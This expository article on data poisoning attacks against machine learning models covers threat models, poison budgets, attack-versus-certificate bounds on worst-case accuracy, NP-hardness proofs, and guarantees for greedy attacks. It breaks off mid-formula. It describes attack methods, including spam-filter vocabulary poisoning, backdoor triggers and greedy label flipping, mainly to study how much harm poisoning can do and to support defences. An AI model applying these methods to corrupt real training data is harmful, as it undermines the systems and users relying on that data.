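# Heuristic poisoning attacks as lower bounds on the vulnerability of neural networks

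## Poisoning attacks and the accuracy that is being bounded

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or changes training examples so that the trained model performs worse or behaves as the attacker wishes. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006, when the target was software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms.

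For the neural networks in common use, nobody knows a practical way to find the most damaging poison. Researchers therefore run the strongest attack they have and report the accuracy that remains. The true worst-case accuracy can be no higher than this figure, but it may be lower.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Test accuracy is the share of examples not used in training that the model gets right. Loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the right ones, and training works by reducing it. The gradient lists how steeply the loss changes with each parameter, which shows which small adjustments will lower it.

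*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a poisoning attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores each email by the words in it. Without breaking into any system, the attacker sends junk messages filled with words from ordinary correspondence. These messages enter the training data as spam, so words such as "invoice" or "meeting" start to count against any message that contains them, and legitimate mail lands in the spam folder. An attacker who has seen some of the victim's mail can copy its vocabulary, and otherwise can use words from a dictionary.

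### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks

The attack on SpamBayes is indiscriminate, meaning it aims to lower accuracy on test data in general. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from targeted and backdoor attacks. Targeted attacks cause errors on specific test inputs. Backdoor attacks plant a pattern, called the trigger, in the training data so that the model gives any later input containing it a label the attacker chose. Against a spam filter, a targeted attack might block one rival company's bids, while a backdoor might let through any message containing a certain odd phrase. A backdoor also requires someone to insert the trigger into the model's inputs after training.

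Terms for indiscriminate attacks vary. NIST classes them as "availability poisoning", Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call them untargeted in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, and Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) liken them to denial of service in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*.

The main quantity here is the loss of general accuracy, which can't be inferred from results on narrower attacks. A network with a working backdoor can keep nearly all of its test accuracy, since clean test images don't contain the trigger. Lowering general accuracy is also harder than carrying out a narrower attack. According to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), whose attack on an image classifier is discussed below, researchers had struggled even to build attacks that lowered a deep network's accuracy by more percentage points than the percentage of data they poisoned.

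### The threat model and the budget

A worst case is meaningful only under stated limits on what the attacker may do. These limits make up the threat model, which Cinà and colleagues divide into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

One limit on the attacker's capability is whether they can change existing data or only add to it. Steinhardt and colleagues allow only additions, arguing that real systems constantly take in new reviews and user feedback, whereas altering stored data would first require a break-in. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) also allows only additions. Other limits concern the content of the poison. In a clean-label attack, the attacker controls the inputs but not their labels. This fits malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared platform but antivirus signatures supply the labels. Poisoned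 images may also have to keep their pixel values within the range of a real picture.

Lu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training data, the model and the training procedure but not the test data. Full knowledge of the system, called the "white-box" setting, is often unrealistic, but NIST and Cinà and colleagues both defend it as a way to examine the worst case. This seems right, because an attacker who knows less can still choose any of the permitted poison sets. The damaging ones are harder for that attacker to find, but the attacker could still pick one by luck.

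The poison budget is the number or share of training examples that the attacker may add or replace. Papers state it in two ways that look alike. Steinhardt and colleagues and Lu and colleagues give the poison as a ratio ε of the clean set: with n clean examples, the attacker adds εn more. The poison's share of the final set is then

$$\frac{\varepsilon n}{n + \varepsilon n} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

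Adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data therefore makes it 2.9% of the final set, a difference small enough to ignore, but adding 30% makes it 23%. When the attacker replaces examples, the natural measure is the poison's share of the final set. The metagradient attack in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* overwrites 1,000 of 40,000 training images, so the poison is 2.5% of the final set and 39,000 clean images remain. An attacker who could only add images would need about 1,026 to reach the same share, and all 40,000 clean images would remain to counteract them.

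The damage an attack does at a given poisoning ratio can also depend on the size of the training set. Lu and colleagues held the ratio at 3% and found that two older attacks on a classifier of handwritten ones and sevens became weaker as the training set grew. The damage from an attack at 3% of a thousand examples is therefore a poor guide to the damage at 3% of sixty thousand.

### The attacker's problem in symbols

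Write D for the clean training set, P for a set of poison, and S for the collection of all poison sets that the threat model permits. Write θ(P) for the parameters that come out of training on D and P together. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{P \in S} \; L_{\text{test}}\big(\theta(P)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(P) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L_{\text{train}}(D \cup P,\, \theta).$$

The attacker chooses the permitted poison that maximises the test loss, given that the victim trains the model to minimise the loss on the clean data plus the poison. This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation contains another. The attacker controls P but can affect θ only through training, so evaluating even one candidate poison requires working out what model a full training run would produce.

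The formula idealises training somewhat, because a neural network's training stops after a set number of steps, seldom at an exact minimum. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, instead write the inner part as a fixed training procedure applied to a permitted dataset. The argument about bounds holds for either version.

Goldblum and colleagues regard poisoning in general as this bilevel problem and treat methods that do not address it directly as heuristics for it. Exact answers are hard to compute even in some simple settings. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that finding a dataset's robustness to a targeted attack is NP-complete when the attacker can change only labels, and they compute a lower and an upper bound instead.

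The formula maximises loss, while most papers on image classifiers report accuracy. Attackers use loss because it has a useful gradient, whereas accuracy changes in steps, one test image at a time. But the poison that produces the highest loss may not produce the lowest accuracy, since a model's loss can be very high if it assigns very high confidence to a few wrong answers. Even a perfect solution to the bilevel problem could therefore miss a poison that lowers accuracy further.

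### Worst-case accuracy and the two bounds

Let A(P) be the test accuracy of the model after training on D and P. The worst-case accuracy is the lowest value that any permitted poison can bring about:

$$A^* = \min_{P \in S} A(P).$$

An attack produces one poison set Q from S. Training the victim on D and Q gives a model with accuracy A(Q), the accuracy under attack. Since A* is the minimum accuracy over all poison sets in S, it cannot be higher than A(Q). This holds for any attack, however crude, as long as Q belongs to S.

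Accuracy under attack is thus an upper bound on robustness, because the model may do worse against some other poison. Equivalently, the loss of accuracy is a lower bound on vulnerability. If the clean accuracy is A₀, the attack causes a loss of A₀ − A(Q), and the largest possible loss, A₀ − A*, is at least that big.

A certificate supplies the opposite bound. It is a proof, usually derived from limits on how far poison can push the model during training, that no permitted poison does more than a stated amount of damage. Sosnin and colleagues call a prediction certified correct if it stays correct for every model that could result from permitted changes to the training data. Count those test examples and divide by the total, and the result is the certified accuracy C. Whatever poison the attacker picks, at least these examples survive, so A(P) is at least C for every P in S, including the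 worst one. Together:

$$C \;\le\; A^* \;\le\; A(Q).$$

Certified accuracy can be well below A* even when the proof for each example is as tight as possible. Suppose one permitted poison causes the model to misclassify the first of two test examples, a different one causes it to misclassify the second, and none does both. Neither example can be certified, so C is 0%, but accuracy under the worst single attack is 50%. Certificates that treat many test examples jointly reduce this gap but take more computation.

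In a hypothetical example, a classifier has 92% accuracy after clean training. An attack with a 3% budget lowers this to 78%, and a certificate for the same budget guarantees 40%. The worst-case accuracy A* is therefore between 40% and 78%, and the greatest possible loss is between 14 and 52 points. If a stronger attack with the same budget then lowers accuracy to 70%, the range for A* narrows to between 40% and 70%, and the greatest possible loss is at least 22 points. A* itself has not changed, and the earlier figure of 78% was a correct but looser bound. The optimality gap, the distance between what an attack achieved and what the best attack could achieve, remains unknown, but it is at most 38 points for the first attack and 30 for the second.

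*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* tests two attacks on a small network that classifies CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 images in ten classes. Gradient Cancelling, previously the strongest method, lowered the accuracy by less than one point while controlling 2.5% of the training set. The new attack, which follows the metagradient (the derivative of final performance with respect to the training data, taken through the whole training run), lowered it from 92.4% to 78%. Treating the first result as a measurement of robustness would therefore have understated the network's vulnerability by more than 13 points, and possibly by much more, since 78% is also only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack. Steinhardt and colleagues warned against this interpretation in 2017 because the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so a defence that withstands the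 known attacks may still fail against a new one.

For loss and error rate, the bounds are reversed compared with accuracy, because higher values are worse. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss or error rate, and a certificate gives an upper bound.

### When the inequality holds

The chain C ≤ A* ≤ A(Q) is valid only if both bounds refer to the same A*, and comparisons across papers often violate this condition.

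An attack's result can be compared with a certified bound only if both apply to the same learner, including any cleaning of the data before training. Steinhardt and colleagues studied a linear classifier whose defender first discards training points that lie far from the centre of their class. For an idealised defender who knows the true centres, they certified an error of at most 7% on handwritten ones and sevens, even with 30% poison added. For a realistic defender, who must estimate the centres from data that already contains the poison, their attack drove the error to 40%. This doesn't contradict the 7% bound, because the two figures apply to different learners.

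The same caution applies when poison is used against a different network from the one it was optimised on. The CIFAR-10 attack used a network altered to make the metagradient usable, for instance by replacing one kind of pooling layer with another. When the same poison was put into the training set of a standard version, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. A* for the standard network is therefore at most 82.6%, and the 78% bound does not carry over. An attack optimised against the standard version might lower accuracy further.

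The budget and permitted inputs must also match. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* reports a smaller effect for Gradient Cancelling than was originally reported, and attributes the difference to the requirement that poison images have valid pixel values. Some mismatches are harmless, though. If one threat model permits everything that another does, its worst-case accuracy can be no higher. An attack that meets the stricter rules therefore still gives a valid bound under the looser ones, and a certificate for the looser rules still holds under the stricter ones. Adding and replacing data do not nest in this way, because replacement removes clean data, which an attacker limited to additions cannot do. A bound for one is therefore not automatically a bound for the other.

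If A* means the lowest accuracy on one fixed list of test images, an attacker may tune the poison on that list and the measured accuracy will still be at least A*. But people usually want to know the accuracy on new data from the same source. In that case, tuning on the test images makes the measured accuracy too low, possibly even below the true A*, because the poison fits the quirks of those images. Tuning on separate validation data avoids this problem. Lu and colleagues set aside 30% of the clean training data for this purpose, retrained the victim from scratch with the finished poison, and only then measured accuracy on the test set.

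Training is also random, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples differ from run to run. A(P) is therefore best understood as an average over random seeds, which a single run only estimates. Lu and colleagues report three runs of their attack on ResNet-18, a common image network, with an average drop of 5.54 points and a spread of 0.03. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), which measures how hard individual test images are to attack, uses 100 random starting points for training on CIFAR-10. The spread between seeds does not include the error from a finite test set. An accuracy of 78% on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.4 points however many times one retrains, so a half-point difference between two attacks may be due to chance.

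Randomness matters for certificates too. The certificates of Sosnin and colleagues hold only for a fixed starting point, data order and training settings, so a single certificate bounds one run and is not comparable with accuracy under attack averaged over seeds. Averaging the certificates over the same seeds makes the comparison valid, because if C is a lower bound on accuracy in every run, the average of these bounds is no higher than the average accuracy, whatever the poison.

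## Why the most damaging poison set is hard to compute

Suppose an attacker may flip 5 labels in a two-class training set of 100 examples. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose the five, and trying them all means training that many models. At one second per model this takes almost two and a half years. For the CIFAR-10 attack described above, the number of ways to choose which 1,000 of the 40,000 images to overwrite is

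$$\binom{40000}{1000} \approx 10^{2029}.$$

The attacker must then choose their replacements. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10^7398 candidates for each of the thousand replacements.

Poison examples usually interact, so an attacker can't reliably find the most damaging set by testing each flipped label separately. Two nearly identical points may do little more harm than one, and a group may shift a model in a way that none of its members could alone. If each flip did a fixed amount of damage regardless of the others, the attacker could test the 100 flips one at a time and keep the five most damaging. That would take 100 training runs, even though the number of possible sets of five is far larger.

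Complexity theory studies whether an algorithm could find the most damaging poison set without checking every possible one. An algorithm is usually called efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. A poisoning problem can be proved NP-hard by a reduction, which shows that a solver for the poisoning problem could also be used to efficiently solve a problem already known to be NP-hard.

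### One poison point against a nearest-neighbour classifier

*Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* (Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld, 2023) gives such a proof for a very simple learner. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and labels a new input by a vote among the k closest ones. It has no loss to minimise, so the attacker can evaluate a candidate poison just by comparing distances. The difficulty of the attack must therefore come from choosing the poison.

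The attacker knows the training data and may insert a few points anywhere, all with one label that they choose. They want the trained model to assign that label to as many inputs as possible on a list of targets. If the targets' true labels differ from it, every success is a test error, so lowering accuracy on a fixed list of test examples is a special case of this problem.

When k = 1, a target takes the label of its nearest training example, so a poison point placed closer to the target decides the label instead. The positions that flip a target therefore form a ball around it, whose radius is the distance to that training example. One poison point flips every target whose ball contains it, so the best position is where the most balls overlap.

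Finding that position is at least as hard as the maximum independent set problem, which is to find the largest group of nodes in a graph with no edge between any two of them. This is a standard NP-hard problem. Vartanian and colleagues convert a graph with d nodes into a set of balls in d-dimensional space, with one axis per node. The ball for node i has radius r and is centred at distance r along axis i, so its surface touches the origin. The ball for an edge between nodes i and j is centred at −r on axes i and j, and its radius is slightly too short to reach the origin.

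Any two of the balls for i, j and their edge overlap, but no point lies in all three. With Euclidean distance, a point inside both node balls can't have a negative coordinate on either axis, so it lies at least r√2 from the centre of the edge ball, whose radius is slightly less than r√2. A poison point that flips the targets of two joined nodes therefore can't also flip the target of their edge.

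The construction then places d copies of the target at the centre of each edge ball. Missing one edge ball now costs d targets, which is as many as all the node balls together could supply. The best poison point therefore lies in every edge ball, and beyond that in as many node balls as possible without including two joined nodes. If the graph has |V| nodes and |E| edges, and its largest independent set has M nodes, the most targets that one point can flip is

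$$|V|\,|E| + M.$$

A chain of three nodes has three node targets and six edge targets, with three copies for each edge. The two end nodes form the largest independent set, so the best point flips all six edge targets and two node targets, or eight of the nine. A point that flips the targets of the first two nodes cannot flip the three copies for the edge between them, so it flips at most five.

One clean training example at the right distance from each target completes the construction. An efficient algorithm for finding the best single poison point could then be used to compute M efficiently for any graph, so the problem is NP-hard even for k = 1 and one inserted point. An appendix extends the result to larger k and larger budgets.

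The proof requires as many dimensions as the graph has nodes. When the number of dimensions is fixed, a 1995 algorithm by Crama, Hansen and Jaumard solves the one-point problem in polynomial time. Its running time grows as n^(d+1) for n points in d dimensions, which is manageable for two features (n³) but not for handwritten digits of 784 pixels (n^785).

### What training adds to the difficulty

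Unlike nearest neighbours, most learners solve an optimisation problem during training, and papers on poisoning often argue from the hardness of bilevel problems in general. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (Mehra and Hamm, 2019) cites a 1991 result by Bard that such problems are NP-hard even when the outer objective is linear and the inner one is quadratic.

A small example shows how an inner optimisation can create this difficulty. The outer player chooses a number x between 0 and 1, and the inner player responds with the largest y that satisfies y ≤ x and y ≤ 1 − x. This y is the smaller of x and 1 − x, so it is zero only when x is 0 or 1. An outer player who needs y to be zero must therefore choose between two values, even though x can vary continuously. Many such choices can encode a hard combinatorial problem.

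Bilevel problems can even be harder than those in NP. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (2023) describes Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP, as the natural class for min-max problems, which ask whether some outer choice works against every inner response. *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (2024) proves that bilevel problems are hard for this class even when both objectives are polynomials of degree at most five. For linear problems in whole numbers, *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming* (2026) shows that the difficulty remains when the number of outer variables is fixed, so having only a few of them doesn't necessarily make the problem easier.

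These results show that some bilevel problems are hard, but poisoning a particular learner may still be easy. One example is ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, when the attacker can change only the numerical target values of k training examples, within fixed limits. The trained weights are a linear function of those values. The attacker can therefore quickly find the exact changes that raise one prediction the most, by calculating how much each example could raise it and changing the k with the largest effects.

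The results on Σ₂ᵖ also assume an inner player who finds an exact optimum, whereas real training follows a fixed procedure. Once the starting parameters and data order are set, anyone can train once to check whether a proposed poison lowers accuracy below 70%. The yes-or-no version of the attacker's problem is then in NP, if training takes polynomial time.

Neural networks add obstacles of a more practical kind. When the training loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, and has a single minimum, calculus gives the direction in which to move the poison. Write u for the poison, v for the parameters, f for the attacker's objective and g for the training loss. As Mehra and Hamm derive it, the direction is

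$$\frac{df}{du} = \nabla_u f - \nabla^2_{uv}\, g\,\big(\nabla^2_{vv}\, g\big)^{-1}\, \nabla_v f.$$

The first term is the poison's direct effect on the attacker's objective, and the second is its effect through the trained parameters. The second term contains the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss for every pair of parameters. For a network with ten million parameters, this matrix has 10^14 entries. The formula also assumes that the Hessian has an inverse and that each poison set leads to only one model. A deep network's loss has many local minima and flat directions, so the same poison can lead to different models under different random seeds and data orders, and the attacker has no formula for any of them.

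Mehra and Hamm avoid the inverse by adding a penalty to the attacker's objective that grows when the parameters are far from a stationary point of the training loss. They prove that under certain conditions their method approaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions for an optimum. But such a point may not be the global optimum, even when training is trivial. For example, suppose a model predicts the mean of ten training values. Nine are clean and average zero, the right answer is zero, and the attacker picks the tenth value x between −10 and 8. The squared error is (x/10)². An attacker who starts at x = 1 and keeps adjusting x to increase the error stops at 8 with an error of 0.64, while −10 would have given 1.00. In high dimensions there may be a vast number of such local optima.

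These obstacles explain why attackers rely on heuristics. They don't prove that every efficient method must fail.

### Reductions that run the wrong way

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, study a defence that trains many sub-classifiers on different subsets of the data and takes a majority vote. They assume that an attacker who changes a training example fully controls every sub-classifier trained on it. They express the largest number of predictions the attacker can change as a binary integer linear program, which maximises a linear function of 0/1 variables under linear constraints. Because such programs are NP-hard in general, they conclude that their problem is too.

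Writing an attack as an integer program doesn't prove that it is hard to compute, because easy problems can be written that way too. For example, to find the largest number in a list, we can assign each number a binary variable, require exactly one variable to be 1, and maximise the number it selects. As *Proximity-based approximation algorithms for integer bilevel programs* (2024) explains, a hardness proof reduces a known hard problem to the given one. Writing an attack as an integer program is a reduction in the opposite direction, which shows that a general solver can handle the attack. Some of the exact solutions discussed later depend on this.

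Chen and colleagues' conclusion is still correct, and a reduction in the right direction is not hard to construct. It starts from exact cover by three-element sets, a standard NP-complete problem (NP-hard and itself in NP). The problem is to decide whether some m sets from a given list cover all of 3m elements. The reduction uses one sub-classifier for each element and one training example for each set, and places each example in the training subsets of the three sub-classifiers that correspond to the set's elements. It then adds 3m − 1 more sub-classifiers that share no training examples with any other, and fills up the remaining subsets with examples that appear only once. All the sub-classifiers agree on a single test input.

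There are now 6m − 1 votes, so the attacker must control at least 3m of them to change the outcome. With a budget of m examples, the attacker can do this only if each changed example corrupts three sub-classifiers and no two examples corrupt the same one. The m corresponding sets then cover every element exactly once, so an efficient method for computing the attack would also solve exact cover efficiently. The argument needs carefully arranged subsets, whereas ordinary bagging draws them at random. It also assumes that the attacker completely controls the affected sub-classifiers. An attacker who can influence them only through poisoned training data may be weaker.

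### Four claims about hardness

Calling optimal poisoning "hard" may mean that nobody knows an efficient algorithm, that none exists unless P = NP, that typical instances are hard, or that even a good approximation is hard to find. The evidence for each is different.

Nobody currently knows an efficient algorithm for finding the most damaging poison set for the neural networks in common use, but someone could discover one without surprising complexity theorists.

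For some simpler learners, it has been proved that no efficient exact algorithm exists unless P = NP. These include nearest neighbours and, as Gupta and colleagues proved, linear classifiers under targeted label changes. *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data* (2023) proves the same for naive Bayes, a classifier based on simple probability tables. The attacker blanks out entries in the training data to make the predictions for several test inputs uncertain. The proof reduces vertex cover, the problem of finding a small group of nodes that touches every edge of a graph, to this attack.

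None of these proofs covers an ordinary neural network trained by gradient descent. We might learn little about a particular benchmark even from a proof for neural networks as a class, because the hard cases could require strange architectures or artificial data. NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows across an unlimited family of problems, whereas CIFAR-10 with one network, one training procedure and one budget is a single problem whose answer is a fixed but unknown number.

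NP-hardness also doesn't show that typical instances are hard, since an algorithm may fail on only a few contrived cases. Vartanian and colleagues computed the best single poison point exactly for small random datasets with ten targets each. In two dimensions it flipped about 27% of the targets, and in 32 dimensions, with Euclidean distance, it flipped all of them. When all the balls share a common point, finding one is a convex problem that can be solved efficiently. Random data in high dimensions can therefore be easy to attack optimally, although the hard instances in the proof are also high-dimensional.

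For interpreting accuracy under attack, it matters most whether good approximations are hard to find, because an attack that always came close to the optimum would give an almost exact measurement. The nearest-neighbour proof doesn't rule out such an attack. For a graph with 10 nodes and 20 edges, the best point flips at most 210 targets. A point that lies in all the edge balls and one node ball is easy to find and flips 201, or 96% of that maximum. The proof therefore shows only that the last few targets are hard to flip.

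Vartanian and colleagues list as an open problem whether a polynomial-time algorithm can always find a single poison point that achieves some fixed fraction of the best possible score. The hardness results here do not show whether such approximations exist for ordinary neural networks. So if an attack lowers accuracy to 78%, NP-hardness is not evidence of whether the true worst case is close to 78% or much lower.

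### Damage that must exist and damage that an attacker can compute

Some theorems show that an attacker can do harm without searching for the best attack. Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* studies a model that Valiant introduced in 1985, in which an adversary replaces each training example with probability β. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows both the true rule and the learner's internal state. The learner must find a rule whose error is below ε on positive examples and also on negative ones.

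Kearns and Li prove that, under very weak conditions on the possible rules, no learner can guarantee this for every distribution of examples unless

$$\beta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The proof uses two rules, A and B, and four inputs, u, v, w and x. Both rules label v positive and x negative. Rule A labels u positive and w negative, and rule B does the opposite. If A is true, u makes up a fraction ε of the genuine positives and v the rest, and the adversary inserts w among the positives. If B is true, w is the rare genuine positive and the adversary inserts u. The negatives work the same way, with x as the common input.

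For ε = 10%, the critical value of β is about 9.1%. At that value, a thousand supposed positives will contain on average 818 copies of v, 91 of u and 91 of w, whether u or w is the fake. The learner therefore can't determine which is fake, however much data it collects or however long it computes. Any rule it chooses will misclassify 10% of the positives or negatives in at least one of the two cases. The critical value equals the poison's share of the data when an attacker adds ε times the clean set, because the adversary needs one fake for every genuine copy of the rare input.

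No learner can avoid this damage on every distribution. The theorem doesn't give a value for the worst-case accuracy A*, because A* is defined for one learner and one dataset. Corrupting 2.5% of the data forces an error of about 2.6% on one class under an unfavourable distribution. With the same fraction corrupted, the CIFAR-10 network discussed earlier lost more than 14 points of accuracy, so the damage to an actual learner can be far greater than the unavoidable minimum.

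Computation can also limit the defender. For the finite sets of rules that Kearns and Li study, a learner with enough data can keep its error below ε whenever β < ε/4 by choosing a rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. Finding that rule may take an exhaustive search.

Another line of work fixes the learner and asks how much an attacker can amplify failures that already occur by chance. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) showed that suitable poison sets exist for any deterministic learner but gave no efficient way to find them. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, supply a polynomial-time attack. It requires a bad outcome that the attacker can check, such as an error on a chosen test input or an overall error rate above some level. Let μ be the probability of this outcome when the m training examples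 are a clean random sample. To raise the probability to at least ρ, the attack replaces on average no more than

$$\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{m\,\ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

examples for a chosen-input error, with an equivalent bound for overall error. All the replacements have correct labels.

The attacker goes through the training examples in order. At each position, the attacker estimates how likely the bad outcome would be if the remaining examples were drawn at random, and replaces the current example only if some replacement would raise this probability by at least about 1/√m or the current example would lower it by that much. A probability can't rise above 1, so there is room for only about √m large increases. The small changes at the other positions mostly cancel out, and a statistical bound on their sum shows that they rarely undo the attacker's gains.

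With 40,000 training examples and ρ = 90%, the formula gives about 1,385 replacements, or 3.5% of the data, if the bad outcome already happens half the time. It gives about 6,900 if the outcome happens 10% of the time. At 1%, the number exceeds the size of the training set, so the formula gives no useful guarantee. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) later obtained tighter bounds and covered smaller starting probabilities.

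The guarantee is therefore weak for large losses of general accuracy. If clean training almost always yields about 92% accuracy, the attack could make a slightly lower accuracy typical, but 78% practically never occurs by chance, so the attack has almost no probability to amplify. The budget in the theorem is enough for the attack to work, but a better attack might need far fewer replacements.

The attack can be impractical even though it runs in polynomial time. With 40,000 examples, the threshold is about half a percentage point, and estimating a probability near one half to that precision takes about 10,000 retrainings. Making one such estimate for each example would take about 400 million training runs, and comparing alternative replacements would take more.

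## Greedy attacks and their distance from the best attack

A greedy attack avoids searching through whole poison sets by choosing one change at a time:

1. Start with the clean training set and list the changes that the threat model permits, such as every label that the attacker could flip.
2. Score each candidate by the damage it would do on top of the poison chosen so far.
3. Make the most damaging change and keep it.
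4. Retrain or update the model, so that the next scores take this change into account.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out or no candidate adds any damage.

Because the attacker rescores the remaining flips after each choice, a flip that would do much the same harm as one already made scores low. But the attacker never reverses an earlier choice.

A greedy attack that trains a model to score each candidate needs about b × c training runs for c candidates and a budget of b changes. For 5 flips among 100 labels, this is 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 + 96 = 490 runs, or about eight minutes at one second each, compared with almost two and a half years for trying every set of five. The method is still impractical for deep networks. Flipping 1,000 labels among 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with nine possible wrong labels, would require about 356 million runs. Attackers therefore usually score candidates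 with a formula or a gradient instead, and the change with the highest score may not be the most damaging one.

### Coverage and the factor 1 − 1/e

Suppose there are three candidate poison points, and each would flip the model's predictions for some of six targets:

- A flips targets 1, 2 and 3.
- B flips targets 4, 5 and 6.
- C flips targets 2, 3, 4 and 5.

With a budget of two, a greedy attacker takes C first because C flips the most targets. A would then add only target 1, and B would add only target 6, so the attack ends with five flips. The best pair is A and B, which flips all six.

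In problems of this kind, greedy choices can't fall arbitrarily far short. Let M be the largest number of targets that any b points can flip, and G the number that the greedy attacker has flipped so far. The best b points would together flip at least M − G of the remaining targets, so at least one of them would flip (M − G)/b or more. The greedy attacker's next choice does at least as well as that one, which closes at least 1/b of the gap between G and M. After b steps the remaining gap is at most

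$$\left(1-\frac{1}{b}\right)^{b} M \;\le\; \frac{M}{e},$$

where e is about 2.718. The greedy attack therefore flips at least 1 − 1/e of the maximum, or about 63.2%.

The argument relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a point never flips more new targets after other poison is added than it would have before. Without this property, the best b points might flip many targets together even though none flips any alone, and the greedy attacker would have no good next step.

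The guarantee is stronger for small budgets. With two points it is 75% of the maximum, so if the maximum is six flips, the greedy attacker gets at least 4.5, which means at least five. The attacker in the example got five, the fewest the guarantee allows.

A single run can also give a tighter limit than the general formula. After the attacker chose C, which flipped four targets, no other point could add more than one. Any two points can therefore add at most two targets to those four, so no pair can flip more than 4 + 2 = 6. The attacker learns this without testing any pairs.

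### The guarantee for nearest neighbours

For a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1, choosing several poison points is exactly a coverage problem, because each point flips every target whose ball contains it. Vartanian and colleagues use a greedy attack for budgets of more than one point. They show that for general k it flips at least

$$\frac{1-1/e}{\lceil k/2\rceil}$$

of the maximum, where ⌈k/2⌉ is k/2 rounded up. This is 63% for k = 1, 32% for k = 3 and 21% for k = 5, whatever the budget.

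Such a guarantee limits the best attack from both sides. Suppose that with k = 1 the greedy attack flips 50 of 200 targets, all of them test examples that the clean model classifies correctly. The best attack flips at least 50, and because 50 is at least 63.2% of the maximum, it flips at most 79. Accuracy under the greedy attack is 75%, so the worst-case accuracy A* is between 60.5% and 75%. With k = 3 the upper limit rises to 158 flips, so A* could be as low as 21%. With k = 5 the limit is 237, more than the number of targets, so it gives no information.

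The guarantee holds only if the attacker solves each single-point step exactly, and those steps are NP-hard. Vartanian and colleagues search for the best point by building up groups of overlapping balls, starting with single balls, then pairs, then triples. They discard any group that contains a smaller group with no common point. The search may take exponential time, but the attacker can stop it early and use the best point found so far. The attacker can also tell whether the search finished. If each step is known only to reach a fraction β of the best possible single-point score, the guarantee falls to (1 − 1/e^β)/⌈k/2⌉. For k = 1 and β = 1/2, this is 39%.

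In experiments on the MNIST handwritten digits, the attacker had 50 targets, a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier with 10,000 training images, and one minute of search per poison point. Ten points were enough to change the predicted label for over half of the targets. The theorem applies only to runs in which every search finished within its minute. For other runs, the number of flips is just a lower bound on vulnerability. Even a completed run limits the best attack only if it flips fewer than 32 targets, because 32 flips are consistent, under the 63.2% guarantee, with a best attack that flips all 50.

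### Poison points that work only together

Suppose a classifier uses k = 3 and a target's three nearest neighbours all have the correct label. Adding one poison point nearby replaces the farthest of the three, and the target keeps its label by two votes to one. Adding two poison points closer than the second-nearest neighbour leaves only one of the original three, and the prediction flips. A greedy attacker who scores each point alone by the number of predictions it flips will give every point a score of zero, and may stop and report no damage.

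This can make the greedy attack almost useless. Suppose 100 targets like this one have balls that overlap in one place, so two poison points there would flip all of them. Another target elsewhere already has a neighbour with the attacker's label, so it needs only one poison point. With a budget of two, the greedy attacker flips that target first. The second point can't flip any other target by itself, so the attack ends with one flip when 100 were possible.

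Vartanian and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the attacker place up to ⌈k/2⌉ copies of a point at once, which is always enough to flip a target if the copies are close to it. In the example, the attacker would score both points together and find the 100 flips. But this also makes the guarantee weaker as k grows, because a budget of b may cover only about b/⌈k/2⌉ different positions, whereas the best attack might spread b points over b positions and combine them in ways the greedy attacker doesn't consider.

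Another remedy is to score votes instead of flips. The first poison point near the 100 targets would then gain 100 votes, so the attacker would have a reason to choose it. But votes on a target matter only if there are enough to flip it, so an attack that is close to the maximum number of votes could still be far from the maximum number of flips.

### Flipping labels at each training step

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, study a system in which a server trains a model by averaging gradients from many workers. The attacker controls some of the training examples, sees the current model, and may flip a limited number of labels at every step. The attacker would ideally choose all these flips to maximise the final loss, but each flip changes the model that later flips act on. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi therefore have the attacker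 consider only the current step and minimise the inner product between the gradient the server receives and the clean gradient. If the inner product is negative, a small training step increases the loss on clean data.

Their main result concerns logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. Let Δ be the clean gradient and Δ_c the part of it that belongs to class c. Changing the label of an example with features x from y to c lowers the inner product by an amount proportional to

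$$\langle \Delta_c - \Delta_y,\; x\rangle.$$

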